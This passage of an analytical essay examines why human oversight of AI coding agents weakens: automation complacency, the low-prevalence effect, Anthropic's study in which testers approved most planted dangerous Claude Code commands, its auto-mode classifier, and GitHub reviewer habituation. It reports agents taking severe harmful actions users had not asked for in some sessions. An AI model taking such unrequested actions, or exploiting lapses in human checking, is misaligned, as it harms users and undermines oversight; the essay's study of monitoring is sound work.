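The result concerns constant reliability rather than high reliability, since some of the people in the constant condition had poor automation throughout. The variable machine had good and bad spells, which seem to have kept people checking. If so, the bad weeks of Claude Code in early 2026 may have made its users better at checking its work for a while, whereas a model that fails at a low, steady rate gives them no such reminder.

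### What competes for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and explained reduced checking mainly by limited attention. Tasks people must do by hand compete for attention with the automated task, which is easy to neglect because it usually goes well without them. On this account, people can check less because they have more to do, even if they trust the machine as much as before.

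A developer who watches a single agent is therefore closer to the single-task condition, while one who runs several agents and answers messages at the same time is closer to the condition in which complacency appeared. Anthropic's engineers are probably more like the second developer, given how much more code they now merge.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following its bad advice. They conclude that this bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. So telling reviewers to be careful, or adding a second reviewer who sees the same reassuring summary, may achieve little.

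That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's experienced customers, who approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. Their new method may suit them well, but experience alone doesn't guarantee that they catch as many errors with it. But a senior engineer knows what the code ought to do, which should raise *d* whenever the engineer looks, even if practice doesn't raise *v*.

### Trusting a machine and relying on it

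Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who said they trusted machines more detected more failures. When the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures, and people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs more research.

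Their broader explanation is that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Someone who distrusts an agent may also merge its work unread because of a deadline. The Anthropic engineers who said they trusted Claude more over time were therefore describing something related to their checking rate, but not the rate itself.

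Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other aspects of how well a person's trust fits a machine. One is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a model that is wrong 20% of the time about as much as one that is wrong 5% of the time, and so will check the first too little or the second too much.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its performance at a particular time. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of routine changes and 30% of security-sensitive ones, and 10 of every 100 changes are security-sensitive. Its overall error rate is 4.8%. If checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 6.7%, a user whose trust matches the agent's average reliability checks nothing. This is a poor decision, because 3 of the 4.8 errors expected in every 100 changes are in the 10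 sensitive ones. Using the earlier figures of 5 minutes for a check and 100 for a missed error, checking just those 10 takes 50 minutes and saves 225 on average.

People who base their trust only on a machine's long-run average are also slow to react when it gets worse. Someone who judged Claude Code by its record over the previous year would have had little reason to check its work more closely in March 2026.

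### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people who examine everything miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls, and report whether it is there. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people are far more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists later studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

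Participants in these experiments have to respond to every image, so the checking rate, *v*, is fixed at 100% and the effect lowers the detection rate, *d*. But eye-tracking studies have found that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it. A reviewer can likewise open a diff and never reach the faulty line. That miss lowers the detection rate if checking is counted in diffs, but the checking rate if it is counted in lines.

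People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says the usual interpretation is that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. In the correction formula, this means that *f*, the share of examined good work that people reject, falls along with *d*. If a better model makes errors rare, corrections will therefore fall by more than errors do.

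Breast cancer screening gives an idea of how large the effect is among experts. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how often specialists missed the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a setting where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, harder cases can't explain the gap, although the two settings may have differed in other ways.

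Suppose code reviewers behaved the same way and examined every change. When the model's error rate is 20%, they catch 88% of errors, so 2.4 defects escape per 100 changes. A better model then cuts the error rate to 2%, and the reviewers catch only 70% of errors. Escaped defects fall to 0.6 per 100 changes, but they would have fallen to 0.24 if reviewers had still caught 88%. Corrections fall from about 18 to 1.4, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

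At very low frequencies the loss can be much greater. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection rises with the logarithm of how often a target appears. Their data came from players of the game Airport Scanner, who searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the 78 kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted only 27% of those targets. At these rates, a drop in an item's frequency from 2% to 0.1% would cut the number in 100,000 bags from 2,000 to 100, but would cut the number missed only from 160 to 73.

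The players responded to how often each kind of item appeared, and code reviewers may do the same. If so, a high overall error rate would not prevent the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who often finds clumsy names and missing tests can still be bad at spotting a particular security weakness that turns up once in a thousand changes.

Some misses are hasty answers, which people can catch if the experiment lets them correct their last response. Others seem to come from boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had participants search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. Among the 60 participants included in the analysis, accuracy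 was lower when their minds had wandered, and after adjusting for mind wandering, the target's rarity had little further effect on accuracy.

The researchers had not expected mind wandering to explain so much. They don't claim that it explains the whole effect, partly because the best models were only slightly better than the others and two decades of research point to other causes as well. They randomly assigned people to rare or common targets, but they couldn't assign mind wandering, which participants reported themselves. Still, the result makes the low-prevalence effect look more like complacency, since in both cases attention drifts away from a task that seldom needs it.

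When their minds had wandered, people also took slightly longer to decide correctly that no target was there. So the time a reviewer spends on a diff may be a poor measure of how carefully they read it.

One remedy is to make the targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this by adding trials with known targets and telling participants afterwards whether they had been right. The added trials reduced the low-prevalence effect. But when people searched for two kinds of rare target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Planting bugs might help code reviewers in the same way, but planting one kind would probably do little to help them find another.

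This also makes it harder to measure checking with planted errors. If planted errors make reviewers more alert, at least when reviewers learn which ones they missed, they will catch a larger share of planted errors than they did of real errors before the test. Planting only a few errors and giving no feedback should affect reviewers less, but the estimate will be noisier.

### Would an ideal monitor have missed them too?

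Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. To call behavior complacent, they wrote, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

Their argument starts from the fact that an operator with several displays can't watch them all at once. A good operator therefore looks most often where trouble is likely or serious, and only occasionally at a display that is nearly always fine. Suppose a fault shows on a reliable gauge for 10 seconds and, given the operator's other tasks, the best strategy is to glance at that gauge every 40 seconds. An operator who follows this strategy perfectly still misses three faults in four. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

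The 1993 experiment counted detections and did not compare participants with such a standard, but its design allows a partial answer. If people with constantly poor automation did worse than those with variable automation, their misses are hard to defend as good strategy, because they had at least as much reason to check. Misses are easier to defend this way among people whose automation was constantly good.

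Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, later tried to supply the missing standard. They modeled the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and assigned a penalty to departures from it. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. This supports the complacency account, but these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. If growing trust had made people careless, their monitoring should have become less efficient. They may instead have been learning a difficult task.

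In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. But under the checking rule for AI outputs, it makes sense to stop checking altogether once the error rate is low enough. The two differ because they assign costs differently, and whether a person counts as complacent can depend on which costs the researcher chooses.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that what looks like complacency may often result from people making decisions under uncertainty. If 10 of every 100 cases are faulty and a screening program flags nine of them with no false alarms, one of the 91 unflagged cases is faulty. A person who becomes less suspicious of an unflagged case is reasoning correctly, since the chance of a fault has dropped from 10% to about 1%. That person will also be more likely to miss the one remaining fault, which is now a rare target. A developer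 who reads an agent's code after its tests have passed is in much the same position.

People can also check too little because they underestimate how often the machine makes mistakes, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when told that errors were rare. Accurate information about the error rate would help them, but it would do much less for someone who already knows the rate and has too many other things to watch.

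Whether anyone is to blame matters little for explaining why corrections fall. An ideal monitor who looks less often at a reliable machine also catches a smaller share of its failures, and logged corrections will decline in the same way. The objection matters more for deciding what to do. If reviewers already divide their attention as well as anyone could, urging them to be more vigilant will only make them miss errors elsewhere, and the only way to catch more errors is to give them less to watch or make each check take less time or effort.

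### When the machine takes over more of the work

Coding agents have also taken on more of the job, which can separately affect the people supervising them. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. At a low degree, the machine might gather or interpret information. At a higher degree, it also recommends or carries out an action. The degree of automation is separate from reliability, since a machine can do most of a job and still make many mistakes.

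For each experiment, the researchers calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it (average correlation 0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more automation did worse (average −0.34). They also tended to know less about what was going on. The harm appeared most likely once the machine not only analysed information but also chose what to do, as any agent that writes and runs its own code does.

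The evidence for the second correlation is weaker than for the first. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and several found no effect. The breakdowns were also complete, so nobody could overlook them. The closest parallel in programming is a developer who has to take over when an agent gets stuck in code the developer has never read. A hidden bug in work that seems finished is different because the developer first has to notice it, though someone who has lost track of how the code works will probably be worse at noticing it too.

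Replying to a critic who pointed to inconsistent results among individual experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning call the meta-analysis's criteria for choosing studies reasonable. But they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. A software team is a good example of their concern, because its members know the code, answer for it afterwards and can run tests on it, while the 1993 participants had two hours with a simulated aircraft. The experiments are good evidence that people can catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when the machine has not improved, but we can infer little from the 20 minutes this took in the simulator about how long it would take a developer.

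## A dangerous command planted among routine permission prompts

Claude Code's users have a monitoring task much like the one in the simulator. In manual mode, which was the default on all plans until August 2026, the agent shows the user each command or file change and waits for permission before going ahead. It can read and search files without asking. Refusing a request is a correction, so the correction rate for commands is the share of command permission prompts that users refuse.

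Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Refusals had apparently fallen from 7% to 3%, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure.

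An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether users are checking the prompts, because most commands are safe and should be approved. Suppose 1 of 100 prompts is dangerous. A user who refuses it, along with 2 harmless commands they wanted done differently, approves 97%, and so does a user who misses it and refuses 3 harmless ones. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that Claude proposed fewer unwanted commands or that users read fewer of the prompts.

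Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore includes few prompts from the people least interested in checking. Their absence should lower the rate, so it probably doesn't explain why the rate rose.

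Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, a far higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also contains much more to disagree with, and little is lost by sending it back because Claude hasn't started the work. The figure does at least show that people who approve nearly every command haven't stopped correcting the agent altogether.

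### One swapped prompt per session

In a study it published in August, Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

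Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

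Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most useful result for explaining why corrections fall, because every session contained exactly one planted command, which kept the danger constant while the refusal rate fell by about 70%. Someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that the agent had become much safer.

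But each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they might have been less likely to block the command even at the start, and part of the 70% would be due to differences between the testers.

The drop, whatever its cause, accounts for a small part of the misses. Testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before the study's own prompts could tire them much.

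### Why real users might catch more, or fewer

One likely reason for that poor start is that the testers had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code. By the checking rule in the first section, reading a prompt isn't worth the effort when a missed danger does the reader no harm. A developer with a real database has more to lose. Suppose reading a prompt takes 10 seconds, the developer recognises three quarters of dangerous commands, and each one that gets through wastes an eight-hour day. Reading is then worthwhile if more than about 1 prompt in 2,200 is dangerous. Developers in that position may well catch more than 13.6%.

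Other features of the study probably made the danger easier to catch than it would be in practice. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real one can look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking to run python3 setup.py. The prompt doesn't show what the script will do, so a user can read every word and still be unable to judge whether the command is safe.

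It is also unclear how many testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them "paid developers". If many seldom used a command line, some of the misses came from a low detection rate rather than skipped prompts. The drop over a session looks more like a fall in the checking rate, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within an hour or two.

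Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was justifying a decision to replace manual approval with its own classifier. It doesn't list the commands it planted. In March it was more cautious, reporting that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in employees' sessions, and that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully. The August study is consistent with this, since it suggests only that few people are that careful. The classifier blocked just 0.4% of harmless actions in the March tests, so it didn't score well by blocking everything.

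Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the view that manual approval lets many harmful actions through. But if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the gap could appear even if both modes were equally safe.

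Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of those 7 and allowed 94% of the rest. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each saw 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests.

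Dangerous requests were far more common in both experiments than in Anthropic's, so the low-prevalence effect may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Hossain's volunteers caught less than Yan's participants even though a larger share of the requests they saw was unsafe. People can also approve fewer bad requests because the prompt contains more information, even when the agent's behavior is the same. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell to 32.5% and the median decision time rose from 16 to 39 seconds.

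### Planting errors to count the ones people miss

Anthropic's experiment is an example of a much older method. Programmers in the 1970s added known bugs to software to estimate how many unknown ones their tests were missing, an idea they took from air defence, where artificial aircraft kept radar operators alert. The estimate assumes that people find planted and real errors equally easily:

real errors in total = real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

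If a team plants 25 bugs and its reviewers find 10, they have caught 40%. If they also find 8 real bugs, there were probably about 20 in total, so about 12 remain.

Airports use the same method every day. Their scanners add stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, then tell screeners whether they caught the false threat. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few and test them before they return to work. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). So people can find planted dangers far more often than Anthropic's testers did, at least when looking for them is the whole job and they regularly learn what they missed.

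But planted dangers can be too easy to spot. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners would probably catch less than 88% of real threats.

Software has the same problem. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that injected bugs can have odd variable names or logic that doesn't fit the rest of the program. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) compared real and planted bugs in 42 hardware designs, using 12 AI models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, most of them written by other AI models, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. An estimate based on the planted bugs would therefore have put the number of missed real bugs at about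 9, about a third of the true number. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a bug introduced by a model is part of code written to look right. Human reviewers may perform differently, but they also have to find bugs in code that looks plausible.

A bias like this could make less checking look like a better model. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, 6 corrections would imply 10 real errors when there were 20. Changes in the catch rate over time are more trustworthy than its level. Screeners who catch more false threats also do better on a certification test, so the method can rank screeners even though it overstates how well they all do. Likewise, a falling catch rate for planted bugs is good evidence of weaker checking if the kinds of real bugs stay the same, but they probably change with each new model.

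Planted targets can also make people more alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* attributes this mainly to a belief that targets have become more common, and not to feedback alone. Anthropic avoided this effect by planting a single command per tester, so it can estimate the average catch rate for a group but not any one person's.

### Estimating errors from what two checkers both find

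Capture-recapture estimates the number of errors without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries a mark. With errors, two people check the same work independently. If the second checker finds 10 errors and the first had found 6 of those, the first seems to catch about 60% of errors. If the first found 12 altogether, there were probably 20. In general:

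errors in total = found by first × found by second ÷ found by both

Suppose that months later the first checker finds only 6 errors, half as many as before. If the second checker finds 5, including 3 of the same ones, the estimated total has fallen from 20 to 10, so the work has improved. If the second checker still finds 10, including 3 of the same ones, the estimated total is still 20, and the first checker now catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%. The second checker's results therefore show whether the work improved or the first checker began missing more errors.

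Anthropic's study allows a rare test of the method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Testers blocked 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The estimated total is 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978, which is only 7% below the true total of 1,053. The error is much larger for the commands that neither caught. Testers and the classifier caught 943 between them, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, when they actually missed 110.

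The estimate is too low because the two sets of catches are correlated. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed, presumably because some commands looked dangerous to both. If the catches had been independent, the testers and the classifier would both have blocked about 127 commands instead of 137. The extra overlap makes each checker seem more thorough than it is, which lowers the estimate of how many errors remain.

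The same thing happens in medicine. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that hospital doctors often record a diagnosis in one database and also report it to the other, so comparing the two undercounts cases. Researchers need at least a third source to test for such dependence. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) recommends at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate. Few teams could assign that many to every change, but they could to a sample, because the method needs only totals. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), inspectors can add up their counts across many separate items.

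### Careful with code, less careful with commands

The 13.6% catch rate is for commands, and developers may catch errors in code at a different rate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about both kinds of checking. Of the 105 who said they read all or most of the agent's code carefully, 61% also said they often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely. Among the others, 67% said so, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

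The 61% may overstate the problem because it includes developers who approve only one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They also didn't ask which actions developers had approved in advance through their settings.

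Saving attention for the code makes some sense, since a developer can read a diff later and undo the change, but a command that deletes a database or sends a password elsewhere may leave nothing in the diff. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among them, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

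Developers describe themselves as more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. More than three quarters said they take extra care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Real users may be that much more careful than the testers, or they may overestimate themselves. A third said they had become less careful over time, which agrees with the direction of Anthropic's result.

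### After automatic approval became the default

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. The classifier now blocks risky actions, and Claude then usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Manual prompts return only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

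Refusal counts in auto mode can't be compared directly with earlier counts. Suppose a user previously saw 1,000 prompts and refused 30. In auto mode, the same 1,000 actions might produce only 10 prompts, of which the user refuses 3. Refusals per action have fallen by 90%, while refusals per prompt have risen from 3% to 30%. Neither change is evidence about the quality of the model or the attention of the user.

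The change may also affect Anthropic's own record. Interventions fell between August and December 2025, before auto mode. But Anthropic also claims that staff corrected Claude less and less over the year to June 2026, and auto mode was spreading inside the company for part of that time. Claude Code team members told Willison that almost everyone there used it by the summer. If Anthropic counts a refused prompt as a correction, some of that decline came from the classifier taking over refusals from staff.

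Comparing only the people who still approve actions by hand won't fully solve the problem. Many of them chose to keep the prompts, and they are probably more careful than those who gave them up. Their refusal rate could be higher than the old average even if nobody reads more closely than before.

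## Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code on GitHub

Most permission prompts leave no public record, but GitHub keeps each code reviewer's verdicts and comments with their dates, so researchers can follow the same person for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

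As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more and objected less. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have grown used to good code and begun to approve by reflex. The researchers favor the last explanation, habituation, and think a rising workload made it worse.

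The reviews come from AIDev, Li and colleagues' collection of agent pull requests. It has only basic facts, such as the title, dates and outcome, for most pull requests, but it also includes the reviews, comments and code for 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The collection stops at August 1, 2025, so the agents in it are well over a year old. It also doesn't cover defects found after a merge.

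### More approvals, fewer change requests

A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order of date, split them at the midpoint and compared the two halves. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. They also divided each person's reviews into ten equal parts and pooled everyone's first tenth, second tenth and so on. From the first tenth to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and change requests fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Yu and colleagues give the same two figures for the change requests in each half, but their figures for the tenths imply a smaller drop there, from about 9% to 7%.)

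The average rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many reviewers' approval rates didn't go up. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% had a higher approval rate in the second half of their reviews, 28% had a lower one and 20% didn't change. The median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so one extra approval in either half changes that half's rate by about 12 points. People who found the agents useless probably gave up before their tenth review, which would tilt the sample towards reviewers whose opinion of agents was stable or improving.

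The approval rates look low because the total includes reviews that only comment. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from about 71% in the first tenth to about 88% in the last.

The approval rate is also per review, not per pull request. Suppose a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it. The rate is one approval in three reviews. If the next pull request needs only one round of comments, its rate is one in two, although the reviewer approved both in the end. The approval rate would therefore rise if agents needed fewer rounds to get a change right, or if reviewers gave up and approved after fewer rounds.

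### Fewer comments can mean better code

Reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments on specific lines of code per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth, a drop of 22%. People whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review on average, while people whose approval rate hardly changed commented about as much as before. The correlation between the change in approval rate and the change in comments was −0.56. Yu and colleagues base much of their case on this pattern. They argue that if reviewers had simply updated their trust on good evidence, they would have approved more code but inspected it as deeply as before.

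A reviewer who thoroughly inspects flawless code has little to comment on, so a fall in comments doesn't establish the argument's claim that people are inspecting less. Suppose a reviewer reads every line and always comments on three quarters of the faults. If changes contain 1.35 faults on average, the reviewer leaves an average of 1.01 comments. If the agent improves and the average drops to 1.05 faults, the reviewer leaves 0.79. This accounts for the whole decline with no change in the reviewer's behavior, and the reviewer would also approve more often. If some people's agents improved more than others', those people would have the largest rise in approvals and the largest fall in comments. The negative correlation would therefore be expected from better code as well as from habituation.

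Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, because a comment-only review must contain a comment, while an approval can be empty. Suppose approvals averaged 0.3 line comments and all other reviews averaged 1.3, and neither figure changed. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then cut line comments per review by about 14%, nearly two thirds of the observed drop.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers pointed to particular names, files and lines about as often as before, and the share of comments that asked a question, proposed code or called for a concrete action stayed between 71% and 75%. So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments had about as much substance as before. This counts against the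 idea that reviewers gave every change only a cursory look. The results fit equally well with reviewers reading some changes properly and approving the rest with little checking, or reading everything and finding less to object to.

In the follow-up, the topics of each reviewer's comments did shift over time. But they shifted in different directions for different reviewers, and moving to another part of the project could also cause such a shift.

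The median time from the opening of a pull request to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, not reading more carefully. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues or left routine agent work until later, but acknowledge that the agents may just have submitted work at different times. Second and third reviews of the same pull request are also timed from its opening, which adds hours when nobody was reading. The delay is therefore weak evidence about the detection rate, *d*.

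### What the controls rule out

To separate experience from calendar time, Yu and colleagues fitted a regression for each reviewer that predicted approval from the date and the reviewer's number of previous agent reviews. They left out 57 reviewers who had always or never approved. Among the other 343, the estimated effect of experience on approval was positive for 65%, while the date made little difference on average.

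Experience and date rise together in every reviewer's history. Someone who reviews two agent pull requests a week reaches the tenth in week five and the twentieth in week ten, and a regression on that person's reviews can't separate the effect of the ten extra reviews from that of the five extra weeks. It can separate them only if the reviewer's pace varies, and 17 reviews is very few for that. The overlap is visible in the study's monthly figures, where approvals of agent changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, nearly as much as they did across the tenths.

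Comparing different people who have done the same number of reviews would work better. If only experience matters, someone on their tenth review in February should approve about as often as someone else on their tenth in June. If only the agents' quality matters, the reviewer in June should approve more often. AIDev includes the dates needed for this comparison, though people who started in June may differ from those who started in February.

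Even a clear effect of experience wouldn't prove habituation, because people also get better at using agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) notes that GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own accounts, so the person who reviews the change may be the one who assigned the task. If that person describes tasks more precisely as they gain experience, the code they review will improve even if the model stays the same.

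Yu and colleagues also found that the monthly median number of changed lines hardly moved. This makes it less likely that agents were just submitting smaller, simpler work, but line counts don't measure the quality of the code.

Another check used 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent. Their approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), which the researchers take as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than any one agent. But they note that all three agents received updates during 2025, so the agents could have improved together. In the full sample, the increases varied more (9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex), and only Copilot's was clearly above zero.

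A change in the mix of agents could also have raised approvals. Codex came out in May 2025, partway through the study. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports that developers accepted 65% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 49% of Devin's and 38% of Copilot's. Someone who switched to Codex would probably have approved more even if no agent had improved and reviewers had checked just as carefully. Switching can't explain most of the rise, because nearly three quarters of the 400 reviewers dealt with only one agent.

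The most informative control is the comparison with changes written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of agent-written ones. By June, they approved agent-written changes about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones. This rules out general leniency, which should have raised approvals of human-written changes too. But improving agents would also produce this divergence, because the people writing code had no reason to improve at the same pace.

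The approval rate for human-written changes fell to 29.1% by June, which neither habituation nor better agents can explain. Developers may have begun giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones. Agent-written changes would then become easier to approve and human-written ones harder, even if the agents and reviewers stayed the same. The fall may also be mostly noise, since the follow-up describes the human rate as having no clear direction.

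None of these controls separates habituation from better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that "we lack a direct measure of agent code quality over time". They add that approving more was rational if the agents did improve. In their follow-up, they name the defect rate after merging as the cleanest test. Habituation is plausible, especially given the laboratory results, but this study doesn't make it a more likely explanation than better agents.

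### Changes merged without a human review

These figures leave out changes that nobody reviewed, so someone who stops checking altogether and merges the agent's work unread no longer counts toward the approval rate. The share of changes that get a human review measures the checking rate, *v*, more directly, but it depends heavily on what counts as a review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of the same 33,596 AIDev pull requests. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had reviews only from AI systems, so people visibly took part in 15.9%. This share is low partly because of which projects use agents most. Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones.

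On agent-written changes, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. These instructions are often corrections, so a count of ordinary review comments would miss them. Duma and colleagues also point out that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without writing anything. They count such changes as unreviewed because they can't tell them apart from changes that nobody read.

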